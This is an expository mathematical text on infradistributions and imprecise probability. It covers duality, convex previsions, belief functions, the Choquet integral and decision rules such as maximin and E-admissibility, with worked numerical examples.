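**Normalisation.** A normalised set values a certain 0 at 0 and a certain 1 at 1, as *h* does: min(0, 0.5) = 0 and min(1, 1) = 1. If a set gives these two gambles the values $v_0$ and $v_1$ instead, replace each member (*m*, *b*) by

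$$\left(\frac{m}{v_1-v_0},\ \frac{b-v_0}{v_1-v_0}\right).$$

If $v_0=0.2$ and $v_1=0.6$, for instance, you subtract 0.2 from every constant and then divide all the weights and constants by 0.4. This fails only when $v_0=v_1$, which happens when the sole minimal point has no weight on any outcome. The agent's worst case is then the same whatever the gamble pays. Bayesian conditioning fails in a similar way on an event of probability zero.

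An *infradistribution* is a non-empty, closed, convex, upper-complete and normalised set of signed a-measures whose minimal points are ordinary a-measures. The value it assigns to a gamble must also vary uniformly continuously with the gamble.

### Legendre-Fenchel duality

An infradistribution assigns a gamble the minimum of the values given by its a-measures, each of which is a linear function of the gamble plus a constant. A minimum of such functions is *concave*, meaning that the value of an average of two gambles is at least the average of their values. Because the measures have non-negative weights, the functional is also *monotone*, so raising payoffs never lowers the value. Conversely, by the duality theorem, every concave, monotone, normalised and uniformly continuous functional on gambles with payoffs in [0, 1] comes from exactly one infradistribution.

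To recover the set from the functional *h*, take any measure *m* and ask what constant it needs so that *m*(*f*) + *b* is never below *h*(*f*). Look for the gamble where *h* exceeds *m* by the most. That excess is the smallest constant that works, and the *convex conjugate* (or *Legendre-Fenchel transform*) is the function that assigns it to each measure:

$$c(m)=\sup_f\,[\,h(f)-m(f)\,].$$

The infradistribution consists of all pairs (*m*, *b*) with *b* ≥ *c*(*m*), and you get the functional back from

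$$h(f)=\inf_m\,[\,m(f)+c(m)\,].$$

Textbooks usually define the conjugate of a convex function ψ as the supremum of *m*(*f*) − ψ(*f*). Setting ψ(*f*) = −*h*(−*f*) turns that definition into the one above. The transform is also used outside this theory. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) uses it to connect information measures, which are functions of probability measures, with functions of a statistician's loss.

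In the two-point example, the functional *h* exceeds the expectation under the measure with weights (0.8, 0.2) by the most at the gamble (5/9, 0), where *h* is 0.5 and the expectation is 4/9. The measure therefore belongs to the set when paired with a constant of at least 1/18.

Geometrically, *h* is a concave surface over the space of gambles, and each minimal point represents a plane that touches the surface from above. The plane's slopes are the weights, and its height at the zero gamble is the constant. The touching plane is *A* near (0.5, 0), with constant 0, and *B* near (1, 0), with constant 0.5. If *h* satisfies positive homogeneity, every minimal plane passes through the origin, so the constants are all zero, as in the envelope theorem.

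The duality is most useful for combining beliefs, because an operation that is awkward on sets may be simple on functionals, or the reverse. Let $K_1$ be the credal set defined only by the price of 0.2 for *a*, and $K_2$ the one defined only by the price of 0.3 for *b*. The lower expectation of (10, 4, 0) is 2 under $K_1$ and 1.2 under $K_2$.

| Operation on the sets | Operation on the functionals | Value of (10, 4, 0) |
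|---|---|---|
| Union (then convex hull) | Lower of the two values | 1.2 |
| Average members of $K_1$ with members of $K_2$, half and half | Average of the two values | 1.6 |
| Intersection | Lowest concave, monotone functional that is at least as high as both | 3.2 |

Intersection is the difficult operation for functionals. The higher of the two values is only 2, but the two prices together imply 3.2. The intersection may also be empty, for example when every measure in one set assigns probability 1 to *a* and every measure in the other assigns probability 1 to *b*. Someone who bets at the combined prices then incurs a sure loss. Aryal and colleagues construct all of their agent's beliefs from single a-measures, using weighted averaging for ordinary uncertainty and union for Knightian uncertainty.

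### What infradistributions can express that credal sets cannot

In the two-point example, *h* assigns min(0.9, 0.5) = 0.5 to the gamble (1, 0) and min(0.45, 0.5) = 0.45 to the gamble (0.5, 0). No credal set gives both values, because halving a gamble halves its lower expectation under any credal set, so (0.5, 0) would have to be worth 0.25.

Positive homogeneity therefore fails, and so does superadditivity, since two copies of (0.5, 0) are worth 0.9 separately but 0.5 together. *Constant additivity*, the rule that adding a sure amount to a gamble raises its value by that amount, also fails. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs of (0.5, 0) gives (1, 0.5), whose value is min(0.95, 0.75) = 0.75, not the 0.95 that the rule requires.

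If we treat these values as prices, they avoid sure loss, because every gamble's expected value under the distribution (0.9, 0.1) is at least its value under *h*. But they are incoherent, and correcting them by natural extension would be a mistake because *B* would no longer have any effect. For small payoffs *h* agrees with *A*, and coherence requires those prices to scale up to gambles of every size. The only distribution that satisfies all the prices is then (0.9, 0.1), so the corrected price of (1, 0) is 0.9.

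Kosoy and Appel later extended the theory from payoffs in [0, 1] to all bounded continuous gambles. This simplifies upper completion because, when payoffs can be arbitrarily large or negative, changing the weights always lowers some gamble's value. The only harmless change is then to raise the constant, so signed a-measures are no longer needed. The conjugate also changes. For urn II, where the probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, a distribution that gives red a probability of 0.3 needs a constant of 0.1 if payoffs stay in [0, 1], but without that limit no finite constant is enough.

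In the extended version, each of the main properties of the functional corresponds to a condition on the minimal points. Write λ for a minimal point's total weight:

| Property | Condition on the functional | Condition on every minimal point | Two-point example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | *h*(*sf*) = *s* *h*(*f*) for *s* ≥ 0 | *b* = 0 | Fails |
| 1-Lipschitz | Changing each payoff by at most δ changes the value by at most δ | λ ≤ 1 | Holds |
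| Cohomogeneous | *h*(1 + *sf*) = 1 − *s* + *s* *h*(1 + *f*) for *s* ≥ 0 | λ + *b* = 1 | Holds |
| Constant-additive | *h*(*f* + *k*) = *h*(*f*) + *k* | λ = 1 | Fails |
| Crisp | *h*(*k* + *sf*) = *k* + *s* *h*(*f*) for *s* ≥ 0 | λ = 1 and *b* = 0 | Fails |

Crisp infradistributions are the credal sets. Any two of homogeneity, cohomogeneity and constant additivity imply crispness, and so does homogeneity together with the 1-Lipschitz property. When payoffs are limited to [0, 1], constant additivity can fail even if every constant payoff has the correct value, as *h* in the example shows. The failure is directly visible in the extended version, where *h* assigns 1.5 to the constant payoff 2.

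Cohomogeneity can be interpreted as a chance that the gamble is never played and the agent receives 1 instead. For *B*, which has weight 0.5 and constant 0.5, that chance is 50%. A-measures with total weight above one are harder to interpret. They can occur even with a single outcome, where there is only one probability distribution and so only one credal set. For example, the functional that values a payoff *x* at √*x* is concave, monotone and normalised on [0, 1], but the weights of its minimal points grow without limit as *x* approaches zero. The extended version requires an upper bound on the weights, so it excludes this functional.

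### Convex previsions, risk measures and variational preferences

Other fields also use minimums of expectations plus constants. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, weaken Walley's coherence condition by requiring the stakes on the gambles you buy to sum to the stake on the one you sell. Being willing to buy a gamble then no longer commits you to buying twice as much of it at the same unit price. If the priced gambles form a linear space that includes the constants, the resulting *convex previsions* are exactly the functionals that are monotone, concave and constant-additive. Their envelope theorem is

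$$\underline{P}(f)=\min_{p}\,[\,E_p(f)+\alpha(p)\,],$$

where *p* ranges over a set of linear previsions and α assigns a number to each. If a certain 0 must also have a price of zero, which they call *centered* convexity, the smallest α is zero. Coherence is the case where α is zero throughout.

A distribution paired with its α is an a-measure of total weight one. So with finitely many outcomes, centered convex previsions are the same as constant-additive infradistributions. They are less general than infradistributions and cannot represent the two-point example, because *B* has weight 0.5. Replacing *B* with the distribution (0.2, 0.8) and a constant of 0.3 gives a centered convex prevision. The value of (1, 0) is still 0.5 and the value of (0.5, 0) is 0.4, so homogeneity fails. But the value of (1, 0.5) is now 0.9, which is 0.5 more than that of (0.5, 0), as constant additivity requires.

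If a convex prevision gives a certain 0 a nonzero price, it can be centered by subtracting that price from every value. Infra-Bayesian normalisation begins with the same step. The convex prevision needs no rescaling afterwards, because constant additivity already makes a certain 1 worth exactly one more than a certain 0. The correspondence is weaker for conditional prices. Pelessoni and Vicig show that a minimum of this form gives convex prices if all the conditioning events have positive probability, but their theorem doesn't establish that all convex conditional prices arise this way.

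In finance, a *risk measure* is the amount of cash you must add to a position to make it acceptable. It increases with potential losses, so in terms of rewards it is a lower prevision with the sign reversed. *Coherent risk measures* satisfy positive homogeneity and correspond to credal sets. *Convex risk measures* drop positive homogeneity, partly because of liquidity, since someone who has to sell a very large holding at once may get a worse price per share. They keep constant additivity, which means that each added unit of cash lowers the requirement by one unit. So a convex risk measure that assigns zero to an empty position corresponds to a centered convex prevision. Because both kinds of risk measure satisfy constant additivity, neither is as general as an infradistribution.

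Economists use the same mathematics to model preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 rule, which uses the lowest expected utility alone, is the crisp case. *Variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, add a penalty *c*(*p*) to the expected utility under each distribution *p* before taking the minimum. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) traces both models to the same duality between acts and beliefs. A common choice of penalty is relative entropy, which measures how far *p* is from a reference distribution. If the reference is (1/2, 1/2) and the penalty equals the relative entropy, a gamble paying utilities (1, 0) is worth about 0.38 and one paying (2, 0) is worth about 0.57, which is less than twice as much. The minimal points form a curve in this case, so no finite list of them determines the functional, unlike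 with *A* and *B*. Each point is still a probability distribution plus a constant, so variational preferences also cover only the constant-additive case.

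## Specifying a credal set with capacities, belief functions and Choquet integrals

A lower expectation assigns a value to every gamble, which is too many values to write down, and a list of vertices can also be very long. In practice, people usually describe a credal set by bounding the probabilities of certain events. For the outcomes *a*, *b* and *c*, two such bounds (at least 0.2 for *a* and at least 0.3 for *b*) defined a triangle of distributions. Each way of stating bounds requires fewer numbers but can't describe every credal set.

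### Capacities

A *capacity* μ gives each event a number from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and enlarging an event never lowers its number. Unlike a probability, a capacity need not be additive. With *n* outcomes there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> events, two of which have fixed values, so specifying a capacity requires up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 numbers, which is 6 for three outcomes and 1,022 for ten.

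The *core* of a capacity μ is the set of distributions that give every event at least the probability μ gives it. The core is closed and convex, but it may be empty. Suppose μ gives 0.8 to each pair of outcomes from *a*, *b* and *c*, and 0 to each single outcome. Each outcome belongs to two pairs, so the probabilities of the three pairs sum to 2 under any distribution. A distribution in the core would need a sum of at least 2.4, so the core is empty. In betting terms, buying a bet that pays 1 on each pair, at 0.8 per bet, costs 2.4 and always returns 2. A capacity μ is a *coherent lower probability* if its core is not empty and μ gives each event the lowest probability that any distribution in the core gives it.

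Coherence is laborious to check event by event. A stronger condition, which guarantees it, is *2-monotonicity*:

$$\mu(A\cup B)+\mu(A\cap B)\ \ge\ \mu(A)+\mu(B)\quad\text{for all events } A, B.$$

The example above fails for "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or *c*", where the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1.6.

### Mass functions and belief functions

A *mass function* *m* spreads a total of one over non-empty events, where a probability distribution spreads it over single outcomes. Mass on {*a*, *b*} is the probability that all you know is "*a* or *b*". The events with positive mass are the *focal sets*. The *belief* in an event *A* is the total mass of the focal sets inside it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap it:

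$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{E\subseteq A}m(E),\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{E\cap A\neq\emptyset}m(E)=1-\mathrm{Bel}(A^c).$$

Suppose *m* gives 0.2 to {*a*}, 0.3 to {*b*} and 0.5 to {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Then:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* or *b* | *a* or *c* | *b* or *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Plausibility | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The core of this belief function is the same triangle as before, and the mass of 0.5 on the full set is the half of the probability that the stated prices left open. (Masses on single outcomes and the full set alone, as here, produce a contamination model, which a later section covers.) To find a lower expectation, move the mass of each focal set to the outcome in it that pays least:

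$$\underline{E}(f)=\sum_{E}m(E)\,\min_{\omega\in E}f(\omega).$$

For the triangle, this is the same formula we got from its vertices, and it gives (10, 4, 0) a value of 3.2. The general version works for every belief function and requires no linear programming.

You can also recover the masses from a capacity, with the *Möbius inverse*:

$$m(E)=\sum_{B\subseteq E}(-1)^{|E\setminus B|}\mu(B).$$

For the full set, the Möbius inverse is 1 minus the beliefs in the three pairs plus the beliefs in the single outcomes: 1 − (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) + (0.2 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.5. Every capacity has a Möbius inverse, but some of its values may be negative. Belief functions are the capacities whose Möbius inverse has no negative values.

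Ordinary information can produce negative values. Suppose you know only that none of the three outcomes has a probability above 1/2. Each pair then has a lower probability of 1/2, and each single outcome has a lower probability of 0. The Möbius inverse is therefore 1/2 on each pair, and since its values must sum to 1, it is −1/2 on the full set. This capacity is 2-monotone, but the negative value means it is not a belief function.

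### From possibility measures to lower expectations

A *possibility distribution* π gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one outcome at 1. The *possibility* of an event is the highest degree among its outcomes, and its *necessity* is one minus the possibility of its complement. If π is 1 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*, then *a* has necessity 0.4 and "*a* or *b*" has necessity 0.9. The corresponding masses are 0.4 on {*a*}, 0.5 on {*a*, *b*} and 0.1 on {*a*, *b*, *c*}. These focal sets are nested. Necessity measures are exactly the belief functions with nested focal sets.

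Possibility distributions suit an expert who gives a narrow range with low confidence and wider ranges with higher confidence. They need only *n* − 1 numbers, as many as a single probability distribution. But every event must have necessity 0 or possibility 1, so the lower bound on its probability is 0 or the upper bound is 1. A possibility distribution therefore can't represent the triangle, which bounds the probability of *a* between 0.2 and 0.7.

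Each model in the following table includes all those above it. The table extends an ordering from *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008).

| Model | Condition | Numbers for ten outcomes | A credal set it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility measure | Nested focal sets | 9 | The triangle above |
| Belief function | No negative masses | Up to 1,022 | Three outcomes, none with probability above 1/2 |
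| 2-monotone capacity | The inequality above | Up to 1,022 | The segment from (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Coherent lower probability | Equals the lowest probabilities over its core | Up to 1,022 | Three outcomes, two of them equally likely |
| Lower expectation | The three coherence axioms | No fixed number | None |

The count for belief functions is a worst case. If a witness reports "*a* or *b*" and is reliable with probability 0.7, the belief function requires only one number, because 0.7 goes to {*a*, *b*} and the remaining 0.3 to the full set. Destercke and colleagues point out that belief functions also have a computational advantage, because the masses are probabilities of sets and a program can therefore sample focal sets at random.

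### Probability intervals and p-boxes

*Probability intervals* bound the probability of each outcome separately, between *l*(*x*) and *u*(*x*), and so take 2*n* numbers. If some distribution attains each bound, the lower probability of an event *A* is

$$\underline{P}(A)=\max\Big\{\sum_{x\in A}l(x),\ 1-\sum_{x\notin A}u(x)\Big\}.$$

Destercke and colleagues cite a proof by de Campos and others that the lower probability defined by intervals on single outcomes is always 2-monotone. It is not always a belief function. For example, the rule that no outcome has probability above 1/2 gives an interval model that is not a belief function. Some belief functions also can't be specified by such intervals. Suppose a fair coin decides between the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and you know nothing about how the outcome within the pair is chosen. The belief function puts mass 0.5 on each pair, so a bet on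 "1 or 2" is worth 0.5. The intervals for the single outcomes are all [0, 0.5], and from these alone the bet is worth 0.

This loss cannot occur with three outcomes, because the complement of a pair is a single outcome, whose upper bound fixes the pair's lower bound. Every coherent lower probability on three outcomes is therefore an interval model, which makes it 2-monotone. A coherent lower probability that is not 2-monotone needs at least four outcomes.

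Another way to specify a credal set with few numbers is to bound the probabilities of nested events. A *p-box* does this for events of the form "the quantity is at most *r*", and Destercke and colleagues generalise it to any nested events. In their example, which we can read as a biased die, an expert puts the probability of "at most 2" between 0 and 0.3, of "at most 3" between 0.2 and 0.7, and of "at most 5" between 0.5 and 0.9. The expected score is lowest when as much probability as possible is on low scores, with 0.3 on 1, 0.4 on 3, 0.2 on 4 and 0.1 on 6, which gives 2.9. Destercke and colleagues prove that such bounds always define a belief function. Here it has a mass of 0.2 on each of {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6}, and 0.1 on each of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}. Moving each mass to the lowest score in its set also gives an expected score of 2.9.

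### The Choquet integral

The *Choquet integral* extends a capacity from events to gambles:

$$\int f\,d\mu=\min f+\int_{\min f}^{\max f}\mu(\{f\ge t\})\,dt.$$

The Choquet integral divides the gamble into horizontal layers and values each layer as a bet on the event that the payoff reaches that height. For (10, 4, 0) and the belief function above, the payoff is at least 4 on "*a* or *b*", which has belief 0.5, and exceeds 4 only on *a*, which has belief 0.2. The integral is 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2, the same as the lower expectation. Using plausibilities gives 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.7 = 8.2, which is the upper expectation.

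Two gambles are *comonotone* if they never rank two outcomes in opposite orders, so neither hedges the other. The Choquet integral is additive for such gambles. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) restates Schmeidler's 1986 theorem that a functional is a Choquet integral exactly when it is monotone, is additive for comonotone gambles, and gives the constant gamble 1 the value 1. The bets on red and on black from urn II are not comonotone, so they can be worth 40 each and 100 together.

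For any credal set, the Choquet integral of its lower probability is at most the lower expectation. As the proof in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) makes clear, the integral takes the lowest probability separately in each layer, while the lower expectation has to use the same distribution in all of them. When the two agree is the subject of a theorem: for a capacity with a non-empty core, the Choquet integral equals the lower expectation over the core for every gamble exactly when the capacity is 2-monotone. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone exact functionals*, prove more general versions. With finitely many outcomes the argument is short:

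1. List the outcomes from highest payoff to lowest, and let $S_i$ contain the first *i* of them. Give the *i*-th outcome the probability $q(x_i)=\mu(S_i)-\mu(S_{i-1})$. The Choquet integral is the expectation of *f* under *q*. For (10, 4, 0), *q* is the vertex (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).
2. Every distribution in the core gives each $S_i$ at least $\mu(S_i)$, so its expectation is at least the Choquet integral. The two values are therefore equal if *q* is in the core.
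3. Suppose μ is 2-monotone, and let $x_i$ be the last member of an event *A* in the list. Apply the inequality to *A* and $S_{i-1}$, whose union with *A* is $S_i$. It follows that removing $x_i$ from *A* lowers μ(*A*) by at most $q(x_i)$. Removing all the members of *A* in this way shows that μ(*A*) ≤ *q*(*A*), so *q* is in the core.
4. Conversely, suppose the two values always agree. A bet on *A* plus a bet on *B* has the Choquet integral μ(*A* ∪ *B*) + μ(*A* ∩ *B*). By superadditivity, its lower expectation is at least μ(*A*) + μ(*B*). Hence μ is 2-monotone.

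### Where the Choquet integral fails

Suppose the credal set is the segment between the distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The gamble (2, 0, 1, 1) has expectation 1 under every distribution in the segment, so its lower expectation is 1. Its Choquet integral with respect to the lower probability is smaller. The gamble pays at least 1 on outcomes 1, 3 and 4, and the first distribution gives this event its lowest probability, 0.5. It pays 2 only on outcome 1, and the second distribution gives that outcome its lowest probability, 0. The Choquet integral is therefore 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

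Using 0.5 as a buying price would be incoherent. The gamble is the sum of a bet on "1 or 3" and a bet on "1 or 4", and each event has probability exactly 0.5 under every distribution in the segment. Anyone willing to pay 0.5 for each bet should be willing to pay 1 for both. The same two events violate 2-monotonicity, because the lower probabilities of their union (0.5) and intersection (0) sum to less than 1.

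The event probabilities still fully determine this segment. They force outcomes 1 and 2 to be equally likely, and likewise 3 and 4, so the core is the segment itself. Natural extension from the event prices, by linear programming, therefore gives the correct price of 1, while the shortcut does not.

### Event probabilities do not determine a credal set

In other cases the event probabilities lose information that no calculation can restore. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, compares two bags of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. The first holds at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, and the second holds equal numbers of blue and yellow. Both bags give the same lower probabilities: 0 for each single colour, 0 for "blue or yellow", and 0.5 for "red or blue" and "red or yellow".

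A gamble that pays 1 on blue, −1 on yellow and 0 on red always has expectation 0 for the second bag. For the first, its expectation can be as low as −0.5, if half the marbles are yellow and the rest are red. (Halpern prints −1, but that would require every marble to be yellow.) Once you learn that the marble is not red, the lower probability of blue is 0 for the first bag and 1/2 for the second.

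The shared lower probability is even a belief function, with mass 0.5 on {red, blue} and 0.5 on {red, yellow}. Its Choquet integral for the gamble is −0.5, which is correct for the first bag but not for the second. So 2-monotonicity guarantees the Choquet formula only if the credal set is the whole core, and the second bag's set is only part of it. Miranda says that Walley's theory starts from gambles because a coherent lower probability usually has infinitely many coherent extensions to them. For a single distribution, by contrast, the probabilities of events determine every expectation.

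### Bounds on a probability, or a measure of evidence?

*The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (Smets, 2013) describes a camp with three posts and one guard. An officer picks the guard at random from three soldiers. If picked, the first soldier would go to post 1 or 2, the second to any of the three posts, and the third to post 1. This puts mass 1/3 on each of {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1}. The belief that the guard is at post 1 is 1/3, and its plausibility is 1.

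Under the credal reading, which fits Dempster's original model, the guard is at post 1 with an unknown probability between 1/3 and 1. Glenn Shafer, who turned Dempster's work into a general theory of evidence in 1976, did not treat belief as a bound of this kind. Smets goes further and removes every reference to a probability over the posts. In his *transferable belief model*, 1/3 is the agent's degree of belief in post 1 rather than a lower bound on an unknown true probability. The officer's lottery gives probabilities for the soldiers, but nothing gives probabilities for how a soldier chooses between posts. Smets argues that even assuming such probabilities exist adds information.

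Smets also challenges people who use belief functions as bounds to explain why their bounds have that special form. The challenge is fair, because "no outcome has probability above 1/2" is a good set of bounds that lacks this form. Dempster's model explains the form when a random process selects sets of outcomes, as the officer does here. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) explains it in terms of betting, where adding one consistency condition to Walley's coherence yields belief functions. But the paper presents that condition as a theoretical justification and grants that in practice people construct the masses directly.

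The two readings assign the same numbers until evidence arrives. Smets then applies Dempster's rule of conditioning, while the credal reading conditions every distribution in the set. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) attributes most errors in discussions of Shafer's ideas to confusion between readings that share the name "Dempster-Shafer theory". Infra-Bayesianism needs the credal reading because its agents minimise expectations over a set of distributions.

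### Capacities in infra-Bayesian work

The main infra-Bayesian papers do not build their credal sets from capacities, which would be too restrictive. (They use the term "belief function" for a different object.) A Choquet integral is always positively homogeneous and constant-additive, so it cannot represent infradistributions such as the two-point example, which has neither property. Some of the learning results also use credal sets defined by linear equations between probabilities, as in the example of the bag with equal numbers of blue and yellow marbles. Bounds on the probabilities of events may fail to capture such sets.

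Infinite spaces raise a further problem, since infradistributions assign values to continuous gambles and a bet on an event is usually not continuous. De Cooman and colleagues give an example on the interval from 0 to 1, where the price of each continuous gamble is its payoff at 0. Only the impossible event and the certain event have continuous bets. Natural extension from the prices of those two bets values every gamble at its minimum, even though the original prices are the payoffs at a single known outcome, 0.

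General capacities would fit a later infra-Bayesian object, the *ambidistribution*, which represents both what an agent can control and what it cannot predict. A crisp ambidistribution is any monotone, positively homogeneous and constant-additive functional on continuous gambles, and need not be concave. The Choquet integral has these three properties for every capacity, even one with an empty core.

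## Choosing an action when expectations are intervals

With a single distribution, you choose the option with the highest expectation. With a credal set, each option has a range of expectations, and the ranges can overlap. Suppose an event has a probability *p* somewhere in [0.3, 0.7], and you can choose one of three options: a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, or a sure 0.4. The expectation of each bet ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The standard decision rules give different answers even in this simple case.

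### Five decision rules

*Maximin* picks the option with the highest lower expectation. *Hurwicz's rule* gives weight α to an option's lower expectation and 1 − α to its upper expectation, so it is maximin when α = 1 and *maximax*, the best-case rule, when α = 0. The other three rules reject some options and may leave several:

- *Interval dominance* rejects an option if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation.
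- *Maximality* rejects an option if some other option has a higher expectation under every distribution in the set.
- *E-admissibility* rejects an option unless some distribution in the set makes it at least as good as all the others.

| Rule | Calculation | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lower expectations are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | The sure 0.4 |
| Hurwicz | Each bet is worth 0.7 − 0.4α | The bets if α < 0.75, the sure 0.4 if α > 0.75 |
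| Interval dominance | No upper expectation is below 0.4 | All three |
| Maximality | Each option beats each other option for some *p* | All three |
| E-admissibility | The better bet is worth at least 0.5 for every *p* | The two bets |

The sure 0.4 is maximal but not E-admissible. It beats the bet on the event when *p* is below 0.4, and it beats the bet against when *p* is above 0.6. Maximality compares options in pairs, so the sure 0.4 only has to beat each bet at some *p*. E-admissibility requires it to beat both at the same *p*, which is impossible.

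Interval dominance and maximality give different results when we add a bet that pays 1.1 if the event happens and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. Its expectation ranges from 0.12 to 0.68, so interval dominance keeps it. But the plain bet's expectation is higher by 0.3 − 0.4*p*, which is at least 0.02 throughout the set, so maximality rejects the added bet.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, proves how the rules are related. Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option passes the interval dominance test. A maximin option is also maximal, because any option with a higher expectation under every distribution would have a higher lowest expectation too. But it need not be E-admissible. For example, the sure 0.4 is maximin but not E-admissible. Interval dominance is the weakest test but takes the least computation. With *n* options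 it requires 2*n* lower and upper expectations, compared with *n*² − *n* for maximality, so Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter.

The rules also respond differently to information. If you learn that *p* is at least 0.45, maximin switches from the sure 0.4 to the bet on the event. The three rejecting rules never bring back an option they have ruled out when the set shrinks, but they may leave more than one option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Williamson's objection that incomparable options lead to paralysis, and replies that representing such conflicts was one of the reasons for using sets. This is a fair defence of the beliefs, but an agent still has to act, so it needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining options.

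Whether a set of probabilities is equivalent to its convex hull also depends on the decision rule. Suppose the sure option is worth 0.6 instead of 0.4. If *p* can be anything in [0.3, 0.7], the sure option is E-admissible, because it is the best option at *p* = 0.5. If *p* can only be 0.3 or 0.7, one of the bets is always worth 0.7, so the sure option is not E-admissible. Maximin gives the same choices for both sets. This difference between the rules matters when inferring a person's set of probabilities from their choices. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares maximin, maximality and E-admissibility for this purpose, using sets that need not be convex or even connected.

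### Why a coin toss can help

In the example with the sure 0.4, you might also be allowed to toss a fair coin, betting on the event if it lands heads and against it if it lands tails. The expected payoff is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 whatever *p* is. The coin is now better than the sure 0.4 under maximin, and the sure 0.4 is no longer permissible under maximality.

A Bayesian never gains by randomising, because under one distribution the expectation of a mixture is the weighted average of the expectations of its parts, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The lower expectation of a mixture, however, is at least the weighted average of the lower expectations of its parts, by superadditivity, and it can exceed them all. Here the two bets hedge each other, as the bets on red and black from urn II did.

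The hedge works only because both bets depend on the same *p*. In Kosoy's bandit problems, each option has its own credal set, and an imagined adversary chooses a distribution from the set belonging to the option the agent picks. So tossing a coin between two options guarantees only the average of what each guarantees alone.

Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when every mixture of the options is available. A maximal option does at least as well as each rival under some distribution, though the distribution may differ from rival to rival. With all mixtures available, the minimax theorem gives a single distribution under which the option does at least as well as every rival. The maximin choice, the coin, is then E-admissible too, because it is a best choice at *p* = 0.5, where a Bayesian would be indifferent between it and either bet. The argument requires the set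 of distributions to be closed. In 2003 Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues showed that pairwise comparison can fail to identify the Bayesian choices when the set isn't closed.

However, once the coin has landed heads, you hold an ordinary bet on the event, with a lower expectation of 0.3. If you are then offered the sure 0.4 again and reapply maximin, you will take it, against your original plan. The guarantee of 0.5 also depends on the coin being fair and independent of the event. If its probability of heads can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, still independently of the event, the guarantee falls to 0.4. If the coin is fair but might be correlated with the event in any way, the guarantee is zero, because the coin could land on the side that gives you the losing bet every time.

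Diffractor and Vanessa take this worry into account in infra-Bayesianism. Their agents follow deterministic policies, and an agent that wants to randomise sends a request to a random number generator in the environment. That generator may be biased, insecure or missing, so the hypothesis has to describe how far the agent can rely on it.

### The axioms for maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), derive maximin from conditions on preferences. An *act* assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world, and mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. They use six axioms:

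1. **Weak order.** You can compare any two acts, and your preferences are transitive. This excludes the incomparable options that maximality and E-admissibility allow.
2. **Certainty-independence.** You prefer *f* to *g* exactly when you prefer a mixture of *f* with a constant act to the same mixture of *g* with that act. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.
3. **Continuity.** If you prefer *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and another is worse. No act is infinitely good or bad.
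4. **Monotonicity.** If *f* gives you something at least as good as *g* in every state, you like *f* at least as much.
5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If you are indifferent between two acts, you like any mixture of them at least as much as either.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** You are not indifferent between all acts.

The important change from standard expected utility is that certainty-independence only allows mixing with constant acts, while the classical axiom allows mixing with any act. Maximin violates the classical axiom. In the running problem, it is indifferent between the bet on the event and the bet against it. Mixing each half and half with the bet against turns the bet on the event into the coin toss, worth 0.5, and leaves the bet against unchanged, worth 0.3. The classical axiom requires continued indifference. Maximin still satisfies certainty-independence because a constant act can't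 hedge anything. Uncertainty aversion excludes maximax, which values each bet at 0.7 but the coin toss at only 0.5.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when they rank acts by their lowest expected utility over some non-empty closed convex set of probabilities, for some utility function. Non-degeneracy makes the set unique. In the proof, certainty-independence gives positive homogeneity and constant additivity, and uncertainty aversion gives superadditivity. A separating hyperplane argument then produces the set, much as in the lower envelope theorem.

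The theorem derives its set of distributions from preferences, so that set may be smaller than the one the evidence allows. The $40 prices for urn II, for example, fitted a much narrower interval than the urn's description allows. The axioms therefore don't require you to assume the worst about everything you don't know.

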